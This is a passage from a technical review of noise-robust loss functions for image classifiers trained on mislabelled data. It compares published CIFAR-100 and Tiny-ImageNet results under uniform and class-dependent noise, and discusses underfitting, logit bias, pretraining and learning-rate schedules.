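The robust losses scored almost the same in all four papers. ANL-CE, for example, scored between 61.6% and 61.8% under uniform noise and between 45.4% and 45.9% under class-dependent noise. The last column looks very different because of CE, which scored 38% to 40% under uniform noise and about 41.6% under class-dependent noise in the other three papers, but 47.8% and 45.5% in Lemire Paquin and colleagues' experiments. A likely reason is that they chose the weight decay separately for each loss.

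Under class-dependent noise, ANL-CE's four-point lead therefore became a tie when the baseline was better trained, and NCE+RCE went from a tie to a deficit. NCE+AUL had already lost to the weaker baseline. The leads under uniform noise were much larger, so all of them remained.

The other three papers agree, but they are not fully independent, because all three have authors at the Harbin Institute of Technology and all four papers use much the same experimental design.

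### Comparing each loss with a network that memorises

A network that memorises its labels should reach an accuracy of roughly its clean accuracy times 1 − η, and this prediction works well for CE at moderate noise rates. Calculating it for each of the other losses, using that loss's own clean accuracy, helps to distinguish a loss that memorises wrong labels from one that learns less even without noise.

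At a 40% noise rate, the yardstick is 60% of the clean accuracy for both tests:

| Experiment and loss | Yardstick | Uniform 40%, points above it | Class-dep. 40%, points above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and Ma: CE | 42.9% | −2.9 | −1.1 |
| GCE | 38.7% | +18.7 | +3.2 |
| NCE+AUL | 41.8% | +15.0 | −3.0 |
| NCE+RCE | 40.8% | +17.3 | +1.3 |
| JAL-CE | 42.4% | +22.0 | +14.3 |
| BQF | 42.9% | +21.7 | +17.4 |
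| Lemire Paquin and colleagues: CE | 46.4% | +1.4 | −0.9 |
| GCE | 36.8% | +19.6 | +3.4 |
| ANL-CE | 42.4% | +19.4 | +3.0 |
| SGCE | 44.8% | +18.7 | −3.7 |
| α-MAE | 44.4% | +21.5 | −2.3 |

CE's accuracies in the two tests differ by about two points in each paper, while GCE's differ by about 16 and SGCE's by 22. So at this noise rate, the gap between the tests comes mostly from how much accuracy a robust loss adds. Every robust loss in the table adds at least 15 points to what a memorising network would score under uniform noise, but most add little or nothing under class-dependent noise, where only JAL-CE and BQF add a lot.

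At higher uniform rates, a large gain can also come from an unusually low CE score. Under 60% uniform noise, GCE reached 46.1% in Hu and Ma's experiments and 46.3% in Lemire Paquin and colleagues', but it led CE by 23.1 points in the first and 17.3 in the second. Hu and Ma's CE score was 5.6 points below its yardstick, which accounts for about a quarter of GCE's lead there. The reason for this shortfall is unclear, but heavy uniform noise alone doesn't explain it, because CE scored within two points of the yardstick in the other paper.

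### GCE: a small benefit and a lower start

GCE's clean accuracy is lower than CE's by 6.9 points in Hu and Ma's experiments and by 15.9 points in Lemire Paquin and colleagues'. At a 40% noise rate, the yardstick retains 60% of that deficit, or 4.1 and 9.5 points respectively.

Under class-dependent noise, GCE does better relative to its yardstick than CE does, by 4.2 points in both papers. That gain just cancels the smaller deficit, producing the tie, but leaves GCE 5.3 points behind where the deficit is larger. The two papers therefore agree on GCE's benefit and differ in how much accuracy it loses before any noise is added.

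Under uniform noise, the same benefit is 21.6 and 18.2 points. The drop to 4.2 fits GCE's formula, which gives little weight to random wrong labels but much more to plausible ones, such as the next class in a CIFAR-100 superclass. Hu and Ma's accuracy curves also fit this explanation. GCE improves quickly early in training, then levels off or declines under several kinds of noise. They attribute this plateau or decline to gradual overfitting of wrong labels.

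Optimised gradient clipping (OGC), which limits the gradient of CE, shows a similar reversal. In Wang and colleagues' variation-bounded paper, it led CE by 19.2 points under 40% uniform noise. Under class-dependent noise, it led by 4.9 points at a 20% rate but trailed by 4.0 at 40%. Clipping mainly limits the influence of labels to which the model gives very low probability, so it could again offer little protection against a plausible wrong label.

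### NCE+AUL: the formula gets the order right but not the size

NCE+AUL has nearly the same clean accuracy as CE, so lower clean accuracy explains little of its deficit. Wang and colleagues' JAL paper suggests that NCE and AUL don't complement each other because both are "active" losses, which explicitly raise only the label's probability. But NCE+AGCE, which also combines two active losses, beat NCE+RCE under 40% class-dependent noise, even though RCE is classed as passive. The distinction is also partly a matter of notation, because the probabilities add up to one and RCE can therefore be written using only the label's probability, just like AUL.

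The slopes of the added losses are more informative. In the JAL paper's CIFAR-100 settings, all three combinations give NCE a weight of 10. The table shows how fast the added loss, multiplied by its weight, falls as the label's probability p increases. The accuracies are Hu and Ma's.

| Part added to NCE | Slope near p = 0 | Slope near p = 1 | Uniform 80% | Class-dep. 20% | Class-dep. 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
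| AUL | 0.54 | 0.38 | 13.1% | 57.9% | 38.8% |
| RCE | 0.40 | 0.40 | 25.6% | 62.9% | 42.1% |
| AGCE | 0.32 | 0.78 | 25.2% | 64.1% | 44.4% |

AUL puts the most weight on labels to which the network assigns a low probability, while AGCE puts the most weight on those that already have a high probability. Correct labels should have a high probability more often than wrong ones, which could explain why AGCE did best under class-dependent noise and AUL did worst.

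It doesn't explain the size of the differences. AUL's slope is always close to RCE's, yet NCE+AUL scored only about half as high as NCE+RCE under 80% uniform noise. AUL's steepest slope is 1.44 times its flattest, a ratio small enough to meet the asymmetric condition for a 40% pair flip. Hu and Ma's training curves show NCE+AUL overfitting late in training, but not why it overfits more than the two similar losses do.

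In the variation-bounded paper, Wang and colleagues combined NCE with three losses whose steepest slopes are 3.5, 5.0 and 5.9 times their flattest on CIFAR-100. The combinations scored 64.8%, 65.4% and 65.5% under 40% uniform noise, and 51.2%, 48.3% and 46.6% under 40% class-dependent noise. A more even slope went with higher accuracy only under class-dependent noise. This fits the theory, which allows much less variation in slope under a pair flip than under uniform noise.

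At a 40% pair flip, the guarantee requires a ratio of 1.5 or less, and none of these losses meets it. At 20% the limit is 4, and only the loss with a ratio of 3.5 meets it, but all three combinations scored about 69%. Meeting the guarantee's threshold therefore made no visible difference to accuracy. The loss with the most even slope also has the steepest slope overall, so it has more weight relative to NCE, and that, rather than the evenness, may explain its better result.

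### SGCE: almost the same weight for every label

SGCE's clean accuracy is only 2.6 points below CE's, yet SGCE scored 3.7 points below its memorising yardstick under 40% class-dependent noise. A network can fall below the yardstick by learning the flip as a general rule. A memorising network should still classify about 60% of bears as it would after clean training. A network that instead labels a whole group of similar bears "leopard" gets all of them wrong, including those with correct training labels.

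SGCE may offer so little protection because of how the experiment scaled the scores. For the unhinged loss, SGCE and α-MAE, Lemire Paquin and colleagues rescaled each image's scores to a vector of length one. With 100 classes, softmax then can't give any class a probability above about 2.7%, so the ideal probabilities from SGCE's formula, such as 0.80 for the true class after a 40% pair flip, don't apply to these networks.

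For example, the network might assign a picture to "bear" as confidently as this limit allows. The table then compares how strongly a "bear" label would raise the "bear" score in training with how strongly another class's label would raise that class's score. A ratio of one means the two labels have equal influence.

| Loss | "Bear" push ÷ other push | Uniform 40% | Class-dep. 20% | Class-dep. 40% |
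|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhinged | 1.0 | 59.9% | 59.1% | 42.6% |
| SGCE, q = 0.65 | 1.9 | 63.5% | 60.4% | 41.1% |
| α-MAE, α = 2 | 4.4 | 65.9% | 68.3% | 42.0% |

SGCE favours the likely label only slightly, and its class-dependent results are within about 1.5 points of the unhinged loss's at all three noise rates. α-MAE favours it more and does much better at 20% noise, but loses this advantage at 40%. At that rate, the network may often be confident in the wrong class, and favouring the likely label then reinforces the mistake.

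This explanation can't be complete, because with a different learning-rate schedule in the same paper, all three losses beat CE at every class-dependent rate. The reversal therefore depends on both the loss and the training procedure.

### JAL-CE: better with concentrated errors, worse with many random ones

JAL-CE and NCE+RCE have more similar formulas than their names suggest. With Wang and colleagues' settings for CIFAR-100, expanding the square in JAL-CE and dropping the constants gives:

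JAL-CE = 5·NCE + 0.4·(1 − p(y)) + 0.01·[p(1)² + … + p(K)²]

NCE+RCE = 10·NCE + 0.4·(1 − p(y))

The sum of squares is at most 1, so the last term of JAL-CE is tiny. JAL-CE differs mainly in giving NCE half as much weight. Under a pair flip, NCE behaves much like CE between the two competing labels, so reducing its weight should help.

But the ideal prediction for NCE+RCE already gives the true class a probability of 0.97 after a 40% pair flip. A better ideal prediction therefore can't explain JAL-CE's 14.6-point lead, most of which must arise during training. Running NCE+RCE with an NCE weight of 5 would test whether that weight is responsible.

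JAL-CE's result under 80% uniform noise is harder to explain. The target a = 20 is well above the theoretical minimum of 5.2 at that rate, yet JAL-CE fell 33 points from its result at 60%, where it was nine points ahead of NCE+RCE. The smaller NCE weight may make learning too slow when each class has only about 100 correct labels, but JAL-CE learned well under 40% class-dependent noise, where the label margin is almost the same.

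JAL-CE trailed NCE+RCE by 2.7 points, but the standard deviation across its three runs was 1.5 points, so chance could account for part of the gap. JAL-FL, a close variant of JAL-CE, trailed NCE+RCE by 4.1 points at the same setting. In the JAL paper's own CIFAR-100 results, older losses also have the two best scores under 80% uniform noise: ANL-CE and its variant ANL-FL.

### Whole rankings

Rank correlation measures how similarly two tests order the same losses. It is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation between the rankings under 40% uniform noise and 40% class-dependent noise is 0.92 for Hu and Ma's 17 losses and 0.02 for the ten from Lemire Paquin and colleagues.

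The two papers still differ on the six losses they share (CE, SCE, GCE, NCE+RCE, NCE+AGCE and ANL-CE), so the choice of losses does not explain the difference. For these six, the correlation between the two tests is exactly 1 in Hu and Ma's results and −0.03 in Lemire Paquin and colleagues'. CE's rank changes the most. It is fifth of the six in both of Hu and Ma's tests, but in the other paper it moves from last under uniform noise to first under class-dependent noise.

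Even the perfect correlation means little, because four of the six losses scored within half a point of one another under class-dependent noise. GCE ranks above CE in both tests, but it leads by 17.5 points in one and 0.1 in the other. Rankings are useful for finding changes to investigate, but the size of each difference matters more.

SCE shows that a loss's settings matter as well as the choice of loss. In Hu and Ma's results, it stayed within 1.3 points of CE in every CIFAR-100 test. The JAL paper's settings for that dataset give SCE's CE term a weight of 6, so the similarity is not surprising. The same paper sets that weight to 0.1 on CIFAR-10, where SCE beat CE by more than 21 points under 40% uniform noise in Hu and Ma's experiments.

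### Reporting the results

Results for uniform and class-dependent noise should stay in separate columns, with no average across the two. In Lemire Paquin and colleagues' experiments, SGCE beats CE by an average of 6.6 points across the six noisy settings, but scores lower than CE in three of them. The average also depends on which noise rates the experimenters chose. Leaving out 60% and 80% uniform noise would reduce it to 0.4 points.

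A report needs to list each loss's noisy scores beside its clean accuracy and a CE score from the same experiment. Readers can easily calculate the memorising yardstick from the clean accuracy, and the CE score shows how strong the baseline was. If CE is far below its own yardstick, as it was under heavy uniform noise in Hu and Ma's runs, the report should note this before claiming a large gain.

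The number after "±" in these papers is the standard deviation across three runs. Judging a difference between two losses requires the standard error of that difference, which for three independent runs per loss is the square root of (s₁² + s₂²)/3, where s₁ and s₂ are the two standard deviations.

| Comparison | Uniform noise | Class-dependent noise |
|---|---|---|
| GCE minus CE, both at 40% | +17.5 (standard error 1.0) | +0.1 (0.7) |
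| NCE+AUL minus CE, both at 40% | +16.7 (0.9) | −3.0 (0.2) |
| SGCE minus CE, both at 40% | +15.7 (0.2) | −4.4 (0.2) |
| JAL-CE minus NCE+RCE, at 80% and 40% | −2.7 (0.9) | +14.6 (0.7) |

Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, so the usual threshold of two standard errors is too lenient, and about four is safer. By this standard, GCE and CE are tied under class-dependent noise, and JAL-CE's deficit under uniform noise is uncertain, at about three standard errors. The other differences in the table are clear.

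Using the same seeds for every loss can make the comparison more precise. Wang and colleagues used seeds 123, 124 and 125 in all their variation-bounded experiments. If runs with the same seed also share the same noisy labels, the experimenter can subtract CE's score from the other loss's score for each seed and report the spread of those differences. Publishing the individual scores lets readers do the same.

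The report should also say which epoch the scores come from. Both of Wang and colleagues' papers use the last epoch. Choosing the epoch with the best test accuracy would require clean test labels and would raise the scores of losses that learn well early and memorise the noisy labels later. A complete entry for GCE could read: "40% class-dependent noise, ring within superclasses: 41.9 ± 1.2% at the last epoch, three runs; CE 41.8 ± 0.3%; clean accuracy 64.6% for GCE and 71.4% for CE."

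## Telling robustness from failure to learn

The drop in accuracy from clean to noisy labels can make a loss look robust when it barely trains the network. A network whose predictions don't depend on the image scores 1% on CIFAR-100 at every noise rate, so its drop is zero.

Underfitting means failing to learn even the clean training data well, and two robust losses, MAE and NCE, underfit badly on CIFAR-100. With clean labels, Lemire Paquin and colleagues got 16.7% test accuracy from MAE and 77.3% from CE. Hu and Ma, also using clean labels, got 29.5% from NCE alone and 71.4% from CE. Wang and colleagues had measured almost the same accuracies for their 2025 JAL paper, 30.0% for NCE and 70.9% for CE.

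| Experiment and loss | Clean | Uniform 40% | Drop | Class-dep. 40% | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and Ma: CE | 71.4% | 40.0% | 31.4 | 41.8% | 29.6 |
| NCE | 29.5% | 19.4% | 10.1 | 20.5% | 9.0 |
| BQF | 71.5% | 64.6% | 6.9 | 60.3% | 11.1 |
| Lemire Paquin and colleagues: CE | 77.3% | 47.8% | 29.5 | 45.5% | 31.8 |
| MAE | 16.7% | 7.3% | 9.5 | 5.6% | 11.1 |

Of the measures compared here, only the clean score shows that NCE learned little. Under class-dependent noise, NCE loses fewer points than BQF, yet BQF classifies almost three times as many test images correctly. Dividing by the clean score still favours NCE, which keeps 70% of its clean accuracy under this noise, while CE keeps only 59%. NCE also beats its memorising yardstick of 17.7% in both tests. Under 80% uniform noise it scores 8.6% to CE's 7.8%, but only because CE has fallen to NCE's level.

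### Why MAE starts slowly

With softmax, the label's probability p rises at a rate of p(1 − p) as its score increases. MAE's gradient with respect to that score has the same size, while CE's is 1 − p.

A new network has no reason to prefer any class, so p starts near 1/K. Putting 1/K into the formulas gives the strength of the first push on the label's score:

| Classes | CE | GCE, q = 0.7 | MAE |
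|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.039 | 0.010 |
| 200 | 0.995 | 0.024 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.008 | 0.001 |

CE's gradient stays about the same size whatever the number of classes, K, while MAE's shrinks in proportion to 1/K. This fits Lemire Paquin and colleagues' results with clean labels, where MAE trailed CE by less than five points on CIFAR-10 (88.8% to 93.5%) and by 60 points on CIFAR-100.

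A higher learning rate helps less than the table suggests, because MAE's gradient grows during training. It peaks at 0.25, when p is one half. With 100 classes, that is 25 times its starting value, so a learning rate large enough for the start may be far too large later. The range of workable rates is narrow even with ten classes. *Enhancing Noise-Robust Losses for Large-Scale Noisy Data Learning* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2023; published at AAAI 2025) tested nine learning rates with a small fully connected network on clean CIFAR-10. MAE scored 49.9% at its best rate, 0.0008, but 22.8% at 0.005, where CE scored 55.0%.

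NCE has a different problem, which is that its gradient starts at CE's divided by K·log K, a factor of about 23 for ten classes and 460 for 100. The gradient stays roughly proportional to CE's as p rises, provided that the other classes share the remaining probability evenly. A larger weight on NCE can therefore offset much of the weakness, which may be one reason why NCE+RCE multiplies NCE by 10 on CIFAR-100. The size of the initial gradient doesn't fully explain how well a loss learns, though, since NCE's is smaller than MAE's on 100 classes and NCE still reached higher clean accuracy.

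The slow start affects both noise tests. When every class has probability 1/K, 40% noise cuts the average push towards the true class to about 60% of its clean value, whether the errors are spread out or concentrated. A loss that scores poorly in both tests and on clean data is probably underfitting.

The usual remedy for underfitting, also described in *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023), is to combine the loss with another, such as CE. α-MAE uses the unhinged loss instead, so for any α the initial gradient on the label's logit has magnitude 1 − 1/K, the same as with CE. α-MAE reached 74.0% accuracy on clean CIFAR-100.

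### Measuring the overlap and adding a logit bias

Staats and colleagues studied the same problem using a distribution of starting outputs rather than a single value of 1/K. They note that a new network's raw scores (logits) roughly follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, however many classes there are. Their calculation has three steps:

1. Fix the labelled class's score at some value.
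2. Draw the other scores at random and average the loss's gradient on the labelled score.
3. Repeat this for many values, then compare the resulting curve with the distribution of starting scores.

The network can learn at a useful speed only if the gradient is large at the scores a new network produces. MAE's gradient peaks when the labelled class has a probability of one half. With random starting scores, this requires the labelled class to score roughly 2.7 for ten classes, 5.1 for 100 and 7.4 for 1,000. The peak moves away from the starting scores as classes are added, and at 1,000 classes Staats and colleagues found almost no overlap between the starting scores and the region of large gradient for several bounded losses.

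Their remedy, the logit bias, adds a constant ε to the labelled class's score before softmax during training. They choose ε so that the label starts with an average probability of 0.15. At that probability, MAE's gradient is about 0.13, whatever the number of classes. This rule gives ε = 0.5 for ten classes, 3.0 for 100 and 5.2 for 1,000. For Tiny-ImageNet's 200 classes, it would be about 3.6. The label is unknown at test time, so the network runs without the bias.

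| Dataset | Classes | CE | MAE | MAE with logit bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no added noise | 10 | 91.3% | 84.9% | 91.3% |
| CIFAR-100, no added noise | 100 | 75.9% | 6.8% | 76.5% |
| WebVision, natural errors | 1,000 | 62.6% | – | 58.7% |

Staats and colleagues used about a million images from WebVision, a collection of web images. The large bias, ε, left the network underconfident once they removed it for testing. Cycling ε between 5.2 and 2.3 during training raised accuracy to 62.7%, the same level as cross-entropy.

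Some losses that had worked with 100 classes also failed on WebVision. GCE with q = 0.7 reached only 13.3% accuracy, and NCE+AGCE reached 7.5%. Staats and colleagues then lowered GCE's q to 0.48, which restores the starting gradient it has with 100 classes, and accuracy rose to 64.9%. They calculated the new q without training any networks, so the improvement is strong evidence that a weak starting gradient caused the failure. For the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet, the same calculation gives a q of about 0.6, so the usual 0.7 is probably a little too high.

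The bias has a cost under noise. It favours whichever label is in the file, so it speeds up learning from wrong labels too:

| CIFAR-100 | No noise | Uniform 20% | Uniform 40% | Uniform 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE | 75.9% | 63.1% | 46.5% | 24.7% |
| MAE | 6.8% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| MAE, ε = 1.5 | 74.8% | 68.3% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| MAE, ε = 3.0 | 76.5% | 61.1% | 44.2% | 26.5% |
| GCE, q = 0.7 | 73.9% | 69.4% | 61.2% | 41.5% |

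With the calculated bias of 3.0, MAE learns clean data as well as CE but is no more robust than CE at 40% noise. Halving the bias lowers accuracy by less than two points on clean labels and raises it by 11.5 points at 40% noise. The bias therefore partly controls a trade-off between fitting the data and robustness, and a comparison of two losses may only reflect where each falls on that trade-off.

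Staats and colleagues tested CIFAR-100 only under uniform noise, but they tested CIFAR-10 under class-dependent noise as well. At a nominal 20% class-dependent noise, the bias raised MAE's accuracy from 80.0% to 91.3%, slightly below CE's 91.6%. Under 20% uniform noise, MAE with the bias beat CE by almost 12 points. The class-dependent test left little room to improve on CE, because CE lost hardly any accuracy.

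### Tiny-ImageNet: thin evidence

Tiny-ImageNet, with its 200 classes, would be a good place to check the CIFAR-100 reversals, but the evidence is thin. The two sets of scores below are from 2024, and neither includes class-dependent noise:

| Work | Uniform rates | Other noise | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 20, 40, 60% | Errors that depend on the image, 20 to 40% | CE, SCE and three other methods, on a pretrained ViT-B/16 network |
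| Kim and colleagues | 0, 20, 50% | none | Whole training methods |

The newer set comes from Wei, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-Language Models are Strong Noisy Label Detectors*, and concerns pretrained networks. Kim and colleagues compared methods that filter, reweight or correct labels, taking most competitors' scores from an earlier paper. These are five of them, averaged over the last ten epochs:

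| Method | No noise | Uniform 20% | Uniform 50% | Drop from 0 to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues' method | 62.7% | 60.0% | 53.0% | 9.7 |
| UNICON | 62.7% | 58.4% | 52.4% | 10.3 |
| NCT | 61.5% | 57.2% | 47.4% | 14.1 |
| M-correction | 57.2% | 56.6% | 51.3% | 5.9 |
| Co-teaching+ | 52.1% | 47.7% | 41.2% | 10.9 |

Arazo and colleagues' M-correction has by far the smallest drop, but it scores below the top two methods at every noise rate. Much of its apparent stability comes from a clean score 5.5 points lower than theirs. However, it starts 4.3 points behind NCT and finishes 3.9 ahead, and a low clean score can't explain that lead.

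None of this shows whether GCE or NCE+AUL would beat CE under uniform noise on Tiny-ImageNet but lose to it under class-dependent noise. A few papers use class-dependent noise on this dataset, but checking for a reversal requires training the same network with CE and the robust losses under both kinds of noise. Until someone makes that comparison, the reversal has been shown only on CIFAR-100. The starting gradients suggest that underfitting would be worse with 200 classes, so a clean-label run matters even more on Tiny-ImageNet.

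### Does pretraining make the losses equal?

A pretrained network doesn't start from random weights, so the argument about starting gradients applies to it less directly. Wei and colleagues used CLIP, a model that has already learned from a very large set of images and captions. They fine-tuned all the weights of its image network on noisy labels. Each cell below gives CE's accuracy at the end of training, followed by SCE's accuracy minus CE's:

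| Dataset | Uniform 20% | Uniform 40% | Uniform 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 86.7% (+0.1) | 82.6% (+1.2) | 77.5% (+0.3) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 81.1% (−1.9) | 76.5% (−0.3) | 71.5% (−0.8) |
| Stanford-Cars | 89.7% (+1.4) | 84.9% (+2.6) | 71.6% (+7.5) |
| CUB-200-2011 (birds) | 80.8% (+2.0) | 72.9% (+5.0) | 55.2% (+8.1) |

CE and SCE are nearly level on Tiny-ImageNet, but pretraining may explain little of this. In Hu and Ma's experiments, SCE also stayed within 1.3 points of CE on CIFAR-100 in networks trained from scratch. On the car and bird datasets, which require finer distinctions, SCE leads by seven or eight points at the highest noise rate, even though those networks were pretrained too. The bird dataset has 200 classes, like Tiny-ImageNet, so the number of classes doesn't explain why SCE's lead is larger on birds.

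Pretraining seems to reduce how much CE memorises. With 60% of labels wrong, a network that memorised its labels would be expected to score at most 40%. With pretrained networks, CE scored 71.5% on Tiny-ImageNet and 77.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 23.0% on CIFAR-100 for Hu and Ma's network, which was trained from scratch. A robust loss therefore has much less damage to prevent in these pretrained networks.

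Wei and colleagues also list GCE's results for four other pretrained networks on Clothing1M, a set of shop photographs with natural labelling errors. GCE's accuracy differed from CE's by between −0.5 and +0.8 points. This fits the idea that pretraining shrinks the differences between losses, but there are no matching runs from scratch, so the dataset or its type of noise could be responsible instead. A proper test would train the same losses on the same noisy labels twice, from random and from pretrained weights. Adding a pair flip would show whether pretraining also helps when a wrong label is common enough for the network to learn it as a pattern.

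Updating fewer weights involves the same trade-off between learning and robustness. Wei and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with visual prompt tuning, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small set of extra ones. Prompt tuning did better on Tiny-ImageNet under heavy noise, but with clean labels, full fine-tuning averaged 2.8 points higher on the car and bird datasets.

### Plotting correct and wrong labels separately

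Test accuracy alone often can't show why a loss did badly, but training accuracy can if the experimenter measures it separately on correctly labelled and mislabelled examples. Arazo and colleagues plotted CE's loss separately for these two groups on CIFAR-10 with 80% noise, and it fell first on the correctly labelled images and later on the mislabelled ones. Accuracy is better than loss values for comparing different losses, because each loss has its own scale.

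After every few epochs, the experimenter runs the network on the training images, with random cropping and any logit bias switched off, and plots:

- **Correct labels fitted:** the share of correctly labelled images for which the network predicts the label.
- **Wrong labels fitted:** the share of mislabelled images for which it predicts the wrong label in the file.
- **True classes recovered:** the share of mislabelled images for which it predicts the true class instead.

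| Pattern | Correct labels fitted | Wrong labels fitted | True classes recovered | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | high | low to the end | high | high and stable |
| Memorisation | close to 100% | rises late towards 100% | rises, then falls | peaks, then falls |
| Underfitting | low | low | low | low, flat or still rising |

Robust and underfitted models both fit few of the wrong labels, so the other two curves are needed to tell them apart. A single run can also move from one pattern to another. Baygorrea and Gomes' MNIST network recovered most of the true digits early on and later memorised the wrong labels.

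Overall training accuracy is a poor way to tell robustness from failure to learn. At a 40% noise rate, a perfectly robust network agrees with 60% of the training labels, but so does a network that fits 80% of the correct labels and 30% of the wrong ones.

Class-dependent noise needs a fourth curve, because a network can fit wrong labels without memorising any of them. With the CIFAR-100 ring, this curve is the share of correctly labelled images that the network assigns to the next class in the ring. If the network predicts "leopard" for 35% of the mislabelled bears and also for 35% of the correctly labelled ones, it has learned the flip as a rule. If it does so for 90% of the mislabelled bears and 5% of the correctly labelled ones, it has memorised individual labels. Averages can hide a few badly affected classes, so it helps to compare the two shares for each class separately.

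These curves could help explain some of the puzzling CIFAR-100 results. JAL-CE fell to 22.9% under 80% uniform noise. A low curve for correct labels would suggest slow learning, while a late rise in wrong labels fitted would suggest memorisation. SGCE scored below its memorising yardstick under 40% class-dependent noise, and the fourth curve would show whether the network had learned the flip.

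## How tuning and the learning-rate schedule change the result

In the main CIFAR-100 comparison by Lemire Paquin and colleagues, the unhinged loss and α-MAE both scored lower than CE at 40% class-dependent noise. With a different learning-rate schedule, both beat CE by almost 16 points on the same test. A loss that looks fragile under class-dependent noise may just have been trained with unsuitable settings.

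### The same losses under two schedules

Both schedules last 200 epochs and start with a learning rate of 0.1. The cosine curve from the main comparison is:

learning rate = 0.05 × [1 + cos(π × epoch/200)]

With the cosine schedule, the learning rate falls to 0.05 by epoch 100 and to 0.01 by epoch 159. With the step schedule, which the paper tests on six of its ten losses, the rate stays at 0.1 for 190 epochs and then drops to 0.01 for the last ten. Each cell below gives the cosine result first, then the step result.

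| Loss | No noise | Uniform 40% | Class-dep. 40% | Lead over CE, class-dep. 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE | 77.3%, 75.2% | 47.8%, 50.6% | 45.5%, 49.1% | – |
| GCE | 61.4%, 66.6% | 56.4%, 64.1% | 40.2%, 49.0% | −5.3, −0.1 |
| ANL-CE | 70.7%, 73.1% | 61.8%, 65.1% | 45.4%, 52.0% | −0.1, +2.9 |
| Unhinged | 74.7%, 72.5% | 59.9%, 65.6% | 42.6%, 64.8% | −2.9, +15.8 |
| SGCE | 74.6%, 73.4% | 63.5%, 66.7% | 41.1%, 50.9% | −4.4, +1.8 |
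| α-MAE | 74.0%, 71.6% | 65.9%, 64.4% | 42.0%, 65.0% | −3.5, +15.9 |

With the step schedule, the unhinged loss and α-MAE each score about the same under 40% class-dependent noise as under 40% uniform noise. GCE, ANL-CE and SGCE still score 13 to 16 points lower under class-dependent noise.

The step schedule gave higher accuracy than the cosine schedule in 35 of the 36 noisy comparisons. Lemire Paquin and colleagues acknowledge that the cosine schedule may not give the best results, but kept it for their main comparison to match earlier papers. Much of the published evidence against robust losses under class-dependent noise therefore comes from experiments using a schedule that may not work well for them.

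Other settings changed along with the schedule. The α in α-MAE went from 2 to 0.25, and the q in SGCE went from 0.65 to 0.35. SGCE also used batch normalisation, which standardises each class's scores across a batch of images, instead of rescaling each image's scores to length one. CE and the unhinged loss give the cleanest comparison, because neither has a parameter of its own and weight decay fell from 0.001 to 0.0005 for both. CE gained 3.6 points and the unhinged loss gained 22.3.

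α-MAE adds little independent evidence. At α = 0.25 it is mostly the unhinged loss, and the two scored within 1.3 points of each other in all seven step-schedule tests.

### Possible explanations

Late memorisation is a plausible cause, though the experiment doesn't isolate it. A high learning rate moves the weights in large steps, which makes it hard to fit individual pictures. The cosine schedule keeps the rate below 0.01 for about 40 epochs, which gives the network time to fit them. The unhinged loss scored close to its memorising yardstick with the cosine schedule (42.6% against 44.8%) and 21 points above the yardstick with the step schedule.

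*A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* proposes that once a network has learned the correctly labelled pictures well, their gradients shrink and the mislabelled pictures account for a growing share of the weight updates. In its MNIST experiments with a constant learning rate, even MAE overfitted uniform noise when training went on long enough. Either raising or lowering the learning rate made CE robust. These runs didn't include class-dependent noise, so they support only part of the explanation.

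Even a little memorising could do more damage under a pair flip than under uniform noise. In the earlier example of classification by vote, small votes made far more errors under a 40% pair flip than under 40% uniform noise, while large votes made few errors under either. If the step schedule makes the network average over more pictures, it should raise accuracy more under class-dependent noise than under uniform noise. With the unhinged loss, accuracy rose by 22 points under class-dependent noise and 6 points under uniform noise.

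This doesn't explain why the other losses gained less. Score scaling may also matter, since only the unhinged loss and α-MAE were trained with both the step schedule and scores of length one. Training SGCE and CE with the same rescaling would test this.

### Tuning on 80% uniform noise

Lemire Paquin and colleagues set aside 10% of the training data for validation and chose each loss's settings at 80% uniform noise. They used those settings at every other noise rate and under class-dependent noise. The search covered weight decay, q for SGCE and α for α-MAE, but not the learning rate.

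Reusing settings tuned on uniform noise probably makes robust losses look worse under class-dependent noise than they need to. A setting can do well at 80% uniform noise by ignoring unlikely labels, but the wrong label in a pair flip is often plausible. Cross-entropy has no parameter of its own to tune, so the mismatch should hurt it less.

The choice of batch normalisation for SGCE may be an example. Lemire Paquin and colleagues found that it worked better than length-one scores with the step schedule. If they compared the two at 80% uniform noise, where they chose the other settings, they could have missed a large gain from length-one scores under class-dependent noise.

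Other papers also suggest that the best settings differ between the two tests. Wang and colleagues varied the target *a* in AMSE, one part of their JAL loss, on CIFAR-10. They found that values of 20 or more were more robust than 10 under 80% uniform noise, but warned that too large a value can prevent the network from fitting the data, particularly under class-dependent noise.

*A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* modified the AGCE loss in two ways, "scaling" and "shifting", to make it learn faster on CIFAR-100. Under 40% uniform noise, scaling reached 56.7% accuracy and shifting reached 48.2%. Under 40% class-dependent noise, shifting was slightly ahead, by 40.8% to 39.7%. Anyone choosing between them by their uniform-noise results would pick scaling, which had no advantage under class-dependent noise.

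### How much separate tuning can add

Hu and Ma used largely the same settings for all types of noise in their main experiments, then tuned their two losses for particular tests:

| Loss and test | Shared settings | Tuned for the test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEF, CIFAR-100, class-dep. 40% | 59.2% | 61.6% | +2.4 |
| BEF, CIFAR-10, class-dep. 40% | 80.7% | 84.0% | +3.3 |
| BQF, CIFAR-10, class-dep. 40% | 81.1% | 84.2% | +3.1 |
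| BEF, CIFAR-10, uniform 80% | 64.5% | 64.5% | 0.0 |

In these two CIFAR-10 tests, tuning improved BEF only under class-dependent noise. The shared settings were evidently already the best found for 80% uniform noise, so they suited that test better than the class-dependent one.

The gains from tuning are large enough to affect rankings. BEF led JAL-CE by 2.5 points on CIFAR-100 with shared settings, about as much as tuning added. On CIFAR-10, it led NCE+RCE by 2.7 points, less than tuning added. Tuning alone could therefore create a lead of this size when a tuned new loss is compared with older losses at their published settings.

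### Weight decay and the strength of the baseline

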